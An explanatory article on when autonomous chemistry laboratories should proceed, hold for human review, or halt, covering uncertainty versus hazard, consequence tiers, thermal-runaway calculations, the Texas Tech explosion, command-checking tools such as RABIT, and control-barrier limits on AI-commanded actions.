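# Safety thresholds in autonomous laboratories: when to halt a synthesis and when to ask a human

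## How an autonomous laboratory decides, and where it can be stopped

In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses the next experiment based on earlier results and machines carry it out. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to look for catalysts, battery materials, dyes and drugs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a drug-discovery robot from 2015, and describes the cycle that its successors still follow: choose an experiment, turn it into instructions, run it, measure the outcome, update the model, and repeat.

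Ordinary laboratory automation repeats a procedure that a person wrote and checked. In an autonomous laboratory, each result changes what the machines do next, so a robot may start an experiment that no person has looked at. Most of these experiments could at worst waste a sample, but a few could wreck an instrument, start a fire or release a toxic gas. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which experiments may go ahead, which must stop and which should wait for a person.

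Whether the software should carry on or call a person depends on more than how confident its predictions are. A confident prediction can be about something dangerous, and a stop has to come while it can still do some good.

### What these laboratories do in 2026

The University of Toronto has 50 self-driving laboratories, according to the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report*, though the consortium says it is still in the build phase. At the University of California, Berkeley, a facility called A-Lab mixes, bakes and x-rays inorganic powders through the night. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures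 in two months and cut the cost of making one protein by about 40 percent compared with an earlier benchmark.

People still do much of the work in autonomous laboratories. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for, and that adapting them takes extensive manual engineering. The paper's own system builds missing robot skills and workflows for itself, but when it made quantum dots in 96 wells, researchers set the goals and approved the plans, according to the project's website. At A-Lab, people decide the direction of research and repair what breaks. This is roughly level 3 on King's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5. At that level, the system picks and runs experiments, but people set the question, the available actions and the boundaries.

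AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, delegates more to software. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a group of language-model agents plans the procedure, writes the instrument code, schedules the machines and evaluates the results. The preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a run that wrote a sentence into 78 strands of DNA and read it back. The run used 25 instruments and took 9,365 hardware steps over 162.9 hours, and people intervened only to refill reagents. Nature published the study on 4 November 2026. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a China Science Daily article (江, 2026), gives 11,382 hardware operations for the full cycle.

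People had a larger role in the published study than those totals suggest. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) reports that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner also quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who objected in Heidi Ledford's news report in Nature that "you set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, a co-author of the study, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps at which a person authorises the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

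Nobody can usefully watch 9,000 steps over a week, so someone has to decide where in the process to involve a person. AutoDNA already tests its instrument code in simulation before running it. This can catch an instruction to measure a sample that is not yet in the instrument, but it does not assess whether the experiment should be done at all.

### One experiment and four places to stop it

A small campaign in Toronto shows where an autonomous laboratory can be stopped. (A campaign is a series of experiments with one objective and stated limits.) In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) looked for the best oxidant to turn p-toluidine, a simple aromatic amine, into an azo dye. They tried six oxidant systems at four strengths, plus four controls, in 28 wells on one plate. This section follows one well, E4, which held potassium permanganate, through the usual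 stages of design, make, test and analyse.

The design step is choosing permanganate at that strength. In Toronto, a language-model agent, a program built around a large language model that can call other software, proposed the screen and chemists reviewed it. Many laboratories use an optimiser instead. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual kind, which relies on a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts an experiment's outcome from its conditions. For each candidate x, the surrogate gives a predicted yield μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and the optimiser picks the candidate with the best score. A common score is μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ sets how strongly the optimiser favours uncertain candidates. Such an optimiser favours conditions with little data, which are the ones a cautious chemist would want to see before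 they are run.

Stopping a synthesis at the proposal stage wastes the least, since nobody has mixed anything yet. Before the Toronto campaign, the researcher approved its objective, measuring method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted wells, and separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The software blocked 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one that the agent sent before it had access. When the researcher later decided to have every well measured, the interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit of 30 injections instead of 20 went into the campaign record without approval. The agent's authority covered only the measurements, and the campaign did not test a gate on a hazardous synthesis.

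To make the sample, the laboratory needs a protocol that specifies how many microlitres to move from each bottle into each well, and in what order. Language-model agents increasingly write these too. AutoLabs, the subject of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), translates experimental goals into robot commands. A stop at this point checks the written protocol before any machine moves. It has to check more than syntax, because a command can be valid code and still be physically dangerous, a problem that *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, calls the "syntax-to-safety gap". One remedy, in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), is to run the protocol in a simulated copy of the laboratory and reject it if the arm would hit something or the reagents could react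 hazardously.

Checks on protocols find mistakes. AutoDNA's code-writing agent found that its program lacked a reagent transfer and would have run the instruments on empty wells. But a simulation can only enforce the rules it has been given, so it won't block a pair of reagents that is missing from its compatibility table.

Once the run starts, software closer to the hardware makes the decisions. A learned robot policy, a neural network trained on demonstrations, turns camera images into arm movements. Firmware, the fixed program inside an instrument, holds a heater at its set temperature or keeps a centrifuge from spinning with its lid open. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a monitor that tracks temperature, contact force and the arm's clearance from glassware, and halts the run when the safety margin gets too small. In their design,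 the interlocks on each device act regardless of the confidence the policy reports. The team has an initial control engine but has not yet trained the policy or validated the safety layer on hardware.

A-Lab also has a simpler stop for everyday problems. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a precursor runs out, the machines halt and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can then check the cameras remotely.

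Next, the laboratory measures the product and analyses the data, and software has to accept the result or question it. Well E4 gave the strongest product signal on the plate. Wells B2 and C4 gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers. An optimiser learns from whatever results the laboratory accepts, so a blank recorded as a true zero would steer later experiments away from a condition that nobody had tested. Stopping at this point is too late to prevent a fire in the current run, but it could prevent a later one, because a false reading of heat release, for example, could help to clear a dangerous run. Sometimes the check comes after publication. A-Lab's 2023 paper in Nature reported dozens of new materials, and it was corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

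### The available responses

At these points a laboratory has five possible responses:

- Proceed: the experiment, or its next step, goes ahead.
- Hold for review: nothing further happens until a person has decided.
- Refuse: the software rejects the proposal, protocol or result without asking anyone.
- Switch to a fallback controller: a simple, predictable program takes over from the learned one, for instance to stop the feed and keep the cooling on.
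- Shut down: the equipment goes to its safe state, the condition in which nothing gets worse if no one acts.

Which of these options is useful depends on timing. If the reagents have not been mixed, the experiment can wait all weekend for a reviewer. Once a reaction is giving off heat, pausing the robot does not stop it, and cutting the power may also cut the cooling. During a run, holding for review usually makes sense only if a fallback controller manages the reaction in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues similarly pair human review with a fallback. Low confidence or stale sensor data would lead to read-only operation, a request for human confirmation, or what they call safe degradation.

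Holding also delays work when nothing is dangerous. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher in Toronto was 8 hours 27 minutes, and in that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. A hold at the start of that stretch could have left the instrument idle throughout.

### Ten repeats and one untried reaction

Suppose a laboratory runs the same reaction ten times and gets yields of 71, 74, 69, 73, 72, 70, 75, 71, 73 and 72 percent. The mean is 72 percent and the standard deviation is 1.8 points. Small differences in pipetting, temperature and measurement cause the scatter. This variation between repeats of the same experiment is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data do not remove it. More data do improve the estimate of the mean. Its standard error is 1.8/√10, or about 0.6 points, and forty repeats with the same scatter would reduce it to about 0.3. The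 next yield would still typically differ from the mean by a couple of points.

When the laboratory has never tried a reaction, the surrogate model has to extrapolate. Three versions of the model that fit the old data equally well might predict 20, 50 and 85 percent. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More measurements can reduce it, and a single run would probably rule out two of the three versions.

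For a model with unknown parameters θ, the two kinds add up to the total variance of the predicted yield y:

Var(y | x) = E[σ²(x, θ)] + Var[μ(x, θ)]

σ² is the variance between repeats, so E[σ²(x, θ)] is the aleatoric part. Var[μ(x, θ)] is the epistemic part, the variance in the predicted mean between versions of the model. The sum is about 3.3 + 0.3 for the repeated reaction and about 3.3 + 700 for the untried one, if repeats of the untried reaction scatter as much as those of the repeated one.

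Real data seldom separate so neatly. Liu and colleagues tested each condition in one well, without replicates, and estimated their measurement uncertainty at about 13 percent. Three of the oxidant systems reached between 6.8 and 8.2 percent of E4's signal at their best, which is too close to rank them. Instruments also drift and reagents age, as Chen and colleagues stress, so ten consistent repeats in March are weaker evidence about July. They also warn that an overconfident surrogate model can keep choosing conditions that look promising but fail in practice, so an uncertainty estimate needs testing before anyone uses it to decide when to stop.

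### Confident and dangerous

This arithmetic doesn't measure hazard, which depends on what can go wrong and how badly. The same ten yields could come from a harmless colour change or from a reaction that could explode if its cooling failed. Uncertainty depends on how well the model can predict, so it can be low when the hazard is high, or the reverse.

| Experiment | Familiar? | Dangerous? | A stop based on uncertainty alone | A sensible response |
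|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salt buffer that the laboratory has made hundreds of times | Yes | No | Proceeds | Proceed |
| Nitration of toluene, a standard reaction that can run away if cooling fails | Yes | Yes | Proceeds | Hold or refuse, unless the equipment suits it |
| An untried blend of food colourings in water | No | No | Holds | Proceed |
| A strong oxidiser in an organic solvent that nobody has paired with it | No | Yes | Holds | Hold or refuse |

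The uncertainty stop handles the buffer and the oxidiser correctly. But it wrongly lets the nitration through, because a long record makes the model's uncertainty low, and it holds the food colourings, which wastes a reviewer's time. A stricter threshold does not help. If the model's uncertainty is 2 points of yield for the nitration and 20 for the colourings, any threshold low enough to stop the nitration also stops the colourings, along with nearly everything else the laboratory might want to explore.

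Where the data exist, the model should predict harm instead of yield, and the predicted probability of harm should be compared with the safety limit. This probability can be high even when the model's uncertainty is low. For example, a model can estimate with little uncertainty that a reaction has a one-in-twenty chance of catching fire. Uncertainty is still useful for indicating how far above the estimate the true probability might lie, and the gap can be wide. Ten runs without an accident are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an accident rate as high as 26 percent per run, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05.

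Sometimes a chemist can put an upper limit on the hazard without a model. Each reaction well in Toronto received 0.1 millilitres of a 20-millimolar solution, which is about 0.2 milligrams of p-toluidine. Even if the reaction gave off 1,000 kilojoules per mole, the well would release some 2 joules and warm by a few degrees. An untried oxidant in that well would be very unlikely to burn anyone. The same reagents at full strength in a one-litre flask could injure someone, though the surrogate model's uncertainty about the yield might be identical. Consequence tiers, which group experiments by their worst credible result, therefore start from the quantities and the reagents.

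## Rating how badly a reaction could go wrong

A consequence tier records the worst credible result of an experiment. In tier A, the laboratory loses a sample or gets a wrong result. In tier B, it damages equipment or has to stop work for a long time. Tier C means injury, fire or a toxic release.

A result is credible, even if unlikely, when it could follow from an ordinary failure, such as the cooling stopping, a pump continuing to run, or a robot picking up the bottle next to the right one. Whoever rates the experiment assesses heat, gas, toxicity and explosion separately, and the worst of the four ratings sets the tier. Neither the surrogate model's confidence nor a long record without accidents affects the tier.

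The danger depends on the surroundings as well as the reaction. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, includes an instruction to take a graduated cylinder off a rack near a sink. The correct response is to refuse and alert someone. Two of the follow-up questions are about a bottle of picric acid, which can explode if shaken when dry.

The letters rank harm by kind rather than by cost. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) describes a freezer failure at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden that went unnoticed for five days over Christmas 2023 and destroyed about 47,100 samples, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars. Lost samples belong in tier A, even though a broken robot arm, which belongs in tier B, would have cost far less.

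### A wrong result that hurt no one

A-Lab's first big paper contains an example of a serious tier A error. The original 2023 abstract, which QxMD reprints, reported that the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The evidence for each compound was an x-ray diffraction pattern that software had interpreted.

In a 2024 paper in PRX Energy, Leeman and colleagues reviewed the products and concluded that none was a new material. They objected, among other things, that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In real powders, elements often share positions, and when this is taken into account, many of the supposedly new compounds look like known ones.

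A-Lab's team later re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

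The count of compounds fell only from 41 to 36, and the platform's identifications mostly held up, but the claim of novelty that had earned the paper much of its fame did not. Nobody was in danger. However, outside crystallographers, reviewers and the team itself had to redo work that a person could have checked before publication, and anyone who used the list in the meantime relied on some wrong entries.

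### If the cooling fails

A reaction that gives off heat speeds up as it warms. HEL Group's *Defining Criticality Classes* describes what can happen when the cooling fails: the temperature rises, the reaction accelerates, and eventually something else in the mixture starts to decompose. In *Process thermal safety*, Stoessel describes a method that starts from such a failure, in which the engineer works out how hot the mixture could get and how long that would take.

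The adiabatic temperature rise is how much the mixture would warm if it kept all the heat of the reaction:

ΔT_ad = Q·c / (ρ·c_p)

If no heat escapes, a reaction raises the temperature of its mixture by Qc/(ρc_p), where Q is the heat released per mole, c the concentration of the reagent that runs out first, ρ the density and c_p the heat capacity per kilogram. For a reaction that releases 150 kilojoules per mole, at 2 moles per litre in a solvent that absorbs 1.8 kilojoules per litre for each kelvin of warming, the rise is 150 × 2 / 1.8, or about 167 K. A mixture that started at 25 °C would reach 192 °C, far above the boiling point of most common solvents. At 0.02 moles per litre, the rise is only 1.7 K.

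The temperature rise also depends on the solvent's heat capacity. A lecture at Masaryk University (2020) gives typical values of 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per kelvin for water, about 1.8 for organic solvents and about 1.3 for inorganic acids. In water, the stronger mixture would warm by 71 K instead of 167 K.

Usually some of the reagent has already reacted when the cooling fails. The maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR, allows for this:

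MTSR = T_p + X·ΔT_ad

T_p is the process temperature and X is the fraction that has yet to react. If all the reagents go in at the start, X can be 1 and the MTSR is 192 °C. If a pump adds one reagent slowly, so that at most a tenth of the total is unreacted in the reactor at any time, the MTSR is about 42 °C. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* specifies that this figure applies only if the feed stops immediately. If the software misses the failure and keeps pumping, the mixture can get hotter than 42 °C. A laboratory should therefore use the lower figure only if something independent of the learned controller stops the pump.

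Next comes the time available. The time to maximum rate is how long a mixture that loses no heat would take to reach its fastest, most violent stage. A thermal-safety text from Purdue University estimates it as:

TMR_ad = c_p·R·T² / (q·E)

R is the gas constant, T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the heat output per kilogram at that temperature, and E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the rate climbs with temperature. Suppose the finished mixture decomposes slowly at 100 °C, giving off 1 watt per kilogram, with an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole. The formula gives 5.8 hours. Cooler mixtures take longer. The temperature at which the time is 24 hours is called TD24, and here it is about 83 °C.

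For operations such as storage and drying, TÜV SÜD Schweiz's *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (2025) accepts TD24, the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 24 hours, as the limit only when the process is short. For longer processes, one option is to use the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is four times the process time. A hold for review counts as process time, so if a finished mixture waits 60 hours over a weekend for someone to look at it, the time to maximum rate should be at least 240 hours. This lowers the limit in this example from 83 °C to about 59 °C.

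Stoessel's criticality classes compare these temperatures with the maximum temperature for technical reasons (MTT). The MTT is the boiling point in an open vessel or, in a sealed one, the temperature at which the pressure reaches the vessel's limit.

| Class | Temperatures, lowest first | After a cooling failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T_p, MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The mixture neither boils nor decomposes |
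| 2 | T_p, MTSR, TD24, MTT | The same, but boiling would not protect it from extra heating |
| 3 | T_p, MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The mixture reaches its technical limit, but decomposition stays slow |
| 4 | T_p, MTT, TD24, MTSR | The mixture reaches its technical limit, and decomposition follows if boiling or venting cannot hold the temperature |
| 5 | T_p, TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | Decomposition takes over before boiling can help |

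The example reaction can fall into several of these classes. Suppose the solvent boils at 66 °C and, for simplicity, TD24 stays at 83 °C throughout.

| Set-up | MTSR | Class | Total heat | Tier, for heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mol/L, one litre, open flask | 192 °C | 4 | 300 kJ | C |
| 2 mol/L, one litre, sealed reactor with a limit of 120 °C | 192 °C | 5 | 300 kJ | C |
| 0.02 mol/L, one litre, open flask | 27 °C | 1 | 3 kJ | A |
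| 2 mol/L, 0.2 mL, open well | 192 °C | 4 | 60 J | B at most |

The first and last rows have the same class because the class does not depend on quantity. But 300 kilojoules can boil off a large part of a litre of flammable solvent, while 60 joules can spatter a robot's deck and perhaps foul an instrument, so a laboratory needs both the class and the quantity to set the tier.

The rating also has to cover every step. In *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process*, the nitration had an adiabatic temperature rise of about 82 K and a TD24 of 95.7 °C. The quench, which normally ends a reaction, had a rise of 197 K, a TD24 of only 37.9 °C and a worse likelihood rating. For this process, software that quenched the mixture as an emergency stop could start the more dangerous of the two steps.

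### What scale changes

A reaction mixture makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. One litre has 5,000 times the volume of a 0.2 millilitre sample but, if the shapes are the same, about 17 times less surface per millilitre, so a reaction that barely warms a well can run away in a flask. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* gives the example of the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a standard way to join two carbon fragments. It can release enough heat to run away at larger scale, though chemists often don't think of its heat as dangerous at the bench. The same review warns that optimisation algorithms may suggest unsafe temperatures or concentrations.

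Small tests have the same problem. *Thermal Conversion of Coal Bottom Ash and Its Recovery Potential* explains that results from milligram samples do not carry over directly to industrial quantities, where heat accumulates. Engineers can still fit a kinetic model to the small test and use it to simulate the large vessel, because the underlying reaction rates are the same. The classical shortcut, the phi factor, corrects for the heat that the test container absorbs. However, Moukhina, in *Abstracts of the 2024 50th Annual NATAS Conference*, simulated different sizes and temperatures and found that this correction often makes a reaction look safer than it is.

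In an autonomous laboratory, a reaction's tier is therefore valid only for the quantity it was assigned for. If an optimiser finds the best conditions in a 96-well plate and passes them to a flask reactor, the larger quantity could move the experiment from tier B to tier C.

Working small reduces the danger from heat, but other dangers remain. One is gas, which the adiabatic temperature rise does not measure. If the 2 mol/L reaction released one molecule of gas for each molecule of reagent, a 0.2 millilitre sample would make about 10 millilitres of gas. In a sealed 2 millilitre well, that would add more than five atmospheres of pressure. A full 96-well plate would make nearly a litre. A litre of gas spread through a small room of 30 cubic metres is about 30 parts per million, while the US workplace limit for phosgene, a highly toxic gas, is 0.1 parts per million.

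Explosives are worse, because a detonation is over before any heat can escape through the walls.

### The Texas Tech explosion

On 7 January 2010, an explosive compound detonated in front of a graduate student at Texas Tech University. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye. His group was studying explosives for a detection programme funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

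According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth. None of the students investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. They knew to keep batches small, but took that to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

The injured student and a first-year colleague had been making 50 to 300 milligrams at a time. They wanted a single batch large enough for all their characterisation tests, including a test of how easily the compound explodes on impact. So they scaled up to about 10 grams, roughly 100 times the professors' limit, without consulting the professors. Small wet samples had not ignited or exploded when struck, and the students assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way. A surrogate model makes the same kind of extrapolation, and here nobody had any data at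 the larger scale.

The accident followed an earlier warning, when another student mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. The professor found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the batch into smaller, less hazardous amounts. The student who later lost his fingers saw this happen, but no one reported the incident outside the research groups.

After the explosion, a review board recommended a limit of 500 milligrams for every laboratory in the programme. The limit followed US Navy guidelines, under which that amount can injure a person but not permanently. An injury is tier C even if it heals, so this limit would not have moved the work to a lower tier. The Texas Tech professors would not accept the risk of injury and chose 50 milligrams. Work with explosives stopped for about four months at Texas Tech and for up to ten at the other universities.

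The university's safety plan followed a federal standard on exposure to hazardous chemicals, so it required written procedures for carcinogens but not for explosives. An autonomous laboratory that based its tier rules on a plan like this would have the same gap.

### Where the numbers come from

The students scaled up partly to measure the hazard. Anyone who works with a new compound faces a similar problem, because some of the most useful measurements need a lot of material. A reaction calorimeter runs the actual reaction and records its heat, from which an engineer can calculate the adiabatic rise and the MTSR. *The Optimization of the Synthesis Process and the Identification of Levobupivacaine Hydrochloride*, a study of a local anaesthetic, used about 100 grams of an intermediate for this measurement. Few discovery laboratories have 100 grams of any new compound, and making that much would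 be reckless when its properties are unknown.

Differential scanning calorimetry, which warms a tiny sample and measures the heat it absorbs or gives off, needs far less material. The protocol at Texas Tech called for 2 milligrams. The technique can show whether a compound decomposes violently and at roughly what temperature, so it is a sensible first test. Further calculations from the thermal data are rougher. E1231-19, a standard from ASTM, covers how to estimate the time to maximum rate, explosion potential and shock sensitivity. It warns that these figures rest on numerous assumptions and that nobody should use them to predict actual performance. They are more useful for ranking compounds by hazard than for deciding that one is safe.

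Without a sample, a chemist can estimate the heat of reaction from the bonds that break and form, or from a similar reaction. Errors in that estimate matter more in concentrated mixtures. An error of 30 kilojoules per mole changes the predicted temperature rise by 33 K at 2 moles per litre, but by only 0.3 K at 0.02 moles per litre. A machine-learning prediction may also be unreliable if the compound is unlike anything in the training data.

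Published knowledge helps mostly with known substances. The National Academies' *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) notes that most institutions' safety plans give only general procedures, so planners need to look up each substance. But Stuart (2023), in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, points out that the papers chemists use to develop procedures describe the risks badly, and that laboratory work is often novel anyway.

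Incompatibility tables list reagents that react dangerously together. One open example is the Chemical Safety Library, which collects hazardous combinations from chemists who have encountered them. In *Chemical Safety Library*, Durbin, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched PubChem, a public chemical database, for more combinations. A match in such a table is a good reason to stop. The absence of a match is only weak evidence that a combination is safe, because the tables include only combinations that someone has found to be dangerous and reported, so a new compound will not be listed.

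### Software that rates hazards

A language-model agent could gather this information and propose a tier. The Toronto campaign had no such agent, and its software checks did not cover chemical hazards. Liu and colleagues suggest adding El Agente Seguro to assess hazards before a researcher approves the campaign's limits. Yeonghun Kang and colleagues introduced this chemical-safety agent in a June 2026 preprint. The Toronto campaign did not use it, so the campaign provides no evidence of how well the agent would assess hazards.

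Tests of other systems give some idea of how far to trust them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios and found them far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. Models have improved quickly, but a study from November 2026 still found many mistakes.

*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 102 synthesis plans together with the laboratory's records on its reagents and equipment. The plans came in sets of three that differed in a single record. In one set, the plans called for 120.5 millilitres of a reagent solution, and the record of the solution's strength varied. The right answer was to approve the plan if the recorded strength was what the plan needed, to reject it if the solution was too weak and would have delivered only 42 percent of the required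 amount, and to ask a person if the strength was missing.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model working alone, averaged 59 percent across the three types of case. ChemTriage, a workflow that makes the models link each requirement to a record, averaged 71 percent. It never rejected a plan that the records supported, but it approved the plan with the missing strength. The models were right 94 to 98 percent of the time when the researchers asked about quantities in isolation, so the main difficulty was judging the plan as a whole.

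A committee of specialist agents did worse, with 46 percent on the cases it shared with ChemTriage. The trouble came partly from ordinary program code, which discarded any objection it could not tie to a specific record and approved the plan if none remained. When the researchers replayed one case, this rule turned a rejection into an approval.

An experiment should start in tier C if its heat of reaction is unknown or a reagent is missing from the tables, and move down only when someone supplies a measurement or a firm upper limit. This rule would put much of discovery chemistry in tier C, but the quantities are often small enough to set such a limit. High explosives release roughly 4 to 6 kilojoules per gram, so a milligram of an unknown solid is unlikely to release more than about 6 joules. Toxicity has no comparable limit, so an unknown compound that might be volatile and poisonous needs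 an enclosure and good ventilation before anyone can justify a lower tier.

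## Limits that apply whatever the model believes

A tier C rating achieves little if the system can override it whenever the model's predictions have low uncertainty. Suppose an optimiser runs the example reaction in a sealed reactor at temperatures from 30 to 75 °C, and the yield improves each time. The surrogate model may then predict a yield of 88 percent at 100 °C, give or take 2 points. At that temperature, the finished mixture would reach its maximum rate of decomposition in 5.8 hours if it lost no heat. The yield data contain no sign of this. The uncertainty is narrow because the versions of the model that fit the data make similar predictions, and none of them includes the decomposition.

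A prediction can also be accurate for the planned experiment but not for the one the robot runs. If the robot picks up the wrong bottle, the model still predicts the outcome for the planned reagent, and its uncertainty stays the same.

Some stops therefore have to be hard limits, rules that block an action whatever the model predicts and however confident it is. A hard limit helps most when it fails for different reasons than the model does. Suppose the model's check misses one dangerous proposal in 50, and a separate rule misses one in five. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous proposal in 250 gets past both. But if the rule uses the model's predicted temperature instead of a measured one, the same error can cause both to miss a proposal, and as many as one in 50 could get through.

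### Checking every command at the Hein Lab

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia does synthetic organic chemistry with a robot arm, a solid-dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Researchers control them with short Python scripts. The dosing device's glass door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. Firmware rarely prevents such accidents because each device's built-in limits cover only that device.

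Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, describe a program that intercepts each command between the script and the device. They took its rules from three sources: three months of recorded commands, which showed regularities such as opening a door before the arm goes in; the laboratory's researchers, whose priorities were mainly avoiding collisions and keeping the hotplate below its limit; and checks already in the scripts. Where the recorded habits conflicted with the researchers' criteria, the team used the researchers' criteria. This produced 11 general rules and four that apply only to the Hein Lab, one of which specifies the direction a red dot on the centrifuge must point.

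RABIT stores the rules as preconditions and postconditions. For the arm to enter the dosing device, the precondition is that the door is open, and the postcondition is that the arm is inside. Before each command, RABIT compares the precondition with the current state of the laboratory. If the precondition fails, it stops the experiment and alerts the user, although an abrupt stop can be dangerous if the arm is holding something volatile. If the precondition holds, RABIT calculates the expected state, sends the command and reads the devices again. If the readings don't match the expected state, RABIT treats the mismatch as a malfunction and stops the experiment.

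To test the tool, a collaborator played an inexperienced programmer and planted 16 bugs in the scripts. The first version of RABIT caught eight, a modified version caught 12, and the modified version with a simulator that checks the arm's path caught 13. It raised no false alarms, and it caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment. However, the team improved the tool on the same bugs that it then counted, so eight out of 16 is a better guide to how RABIT would handle an unanticipated fault. Wattoo and colleagues warn that none of these rates shows how often the tool would catch unsafe behaviour in ordinary use.

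One of the bugs sent a robot arm to a spot already occupied by a second arm, and the two collided without an alarm. The arms came from different manufacturers and used different coordinate systems. When the team tried to convert both to a common system, the positions were off by 3 centimetres on average. As a workaround, they let only one arm move at a time, or put a virtual wall between the two. Another bug deleted the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without it because the gripper had no sensor to detect whether it was holding a vial. RABIT also does not account for people nearby.

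The basic check adds about 0.03 seconds, or 1.5 percent, to the time per command. With the simulator, the delay is about 2 seconds, which more than doubles the time per command. Most of that delay comes from the simulator's graphical interface, which the team planned to bypass. In a run with 9,365 hardware steps, like AutoDNA's, the basic check would add about five minutes, and the simulator would add about five hours if every step needed it.

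Rules also take work to set up, and they can contain mistakes. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment to RABIT, and debugging the description took another four. One error was a minus sign in a location. A laboratory should therefore try to break each limit before relying on it. Wattoo and colleagues did this for every rule, using a simulator and a testbed with cardboard equipment.

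### Limits as inequalities

Most of RABIT's rules concern conditions that are either true or false, such as whether a door is open. Temperatures and concentrations vary continuously, and *Safe-SDL* proposes a mathematical treatment for them. It borrows a term from automated driving, the operational design domain, which means the conditions under which a system is designed to work. In a laboratory, this becomes a set of inequalities:

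C = {x : c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every i from 1 to m}

Here x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of material. Each function c_i expresses one requirement. For a heater that must stay at or below 150 °C, the function is T − 150.

The maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) can serve as a limit in the same way. For the 2 mol/L example in an open flask, where the solvent boils at 66 °C, the requirement is:

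c(x) = T + 167·X − 66 ≤ 0

T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and X is the fraction of the reagent that has not reacted. If all the reagent goes in at once at 25 °C, c is 126 and the rule blocks the step. If no more than a tenth is unreacted at any time, c is at most −24 and the step can go ahead, provided the feed stops when the cooling fails. The formula does not include the predicted yield, so a confident prediction of a high yield does not affect whether the rule blocks a step.

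A controller also has to keep a running process inside the limits. For this, *Safe-SDL* uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The framework assumes that the state changes according to:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

The first term is what happens without any command, such as heat from the reaction. The second is the effect of the command u, such as a pump speed. A command is acceptable if:

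∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which the safety margin h is changing. The function α is zero at the edge and grows with the margin, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly near the edge, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the acceptable commands, the controller picks the one closest to what the AI system wanted:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖²

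A safe command therefore passes unchanged, and an unsafe one gets the smallest correction that makes it acceptable.

Suppose a pump feeds the example reaction slowly, and at most a tenth of the reagent may be unreacted. Let u be the fraction of the total that the pump adds each minute. If a tenth of the unreacted reagent is used up per minute, X changes at a rate of u − 0.1X. The margin is h = 0.1 − X. With α(h) = 0.2h, the condition becomes:

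u ≤ 0.1X + 0.2(0.1 − X)

When X is 0.08, the pump may add up to 1.2 percent of the reagent per minute. If the optimiser commands 1 percent, the controller does not change it. If the optimiser commands 5 percent to finish sooner, the controller reduces it to 1.2 percent. When X reaches its limit of 0.1, the pump may add up to 1 percent per minute, which is as much as the reaction uses up.

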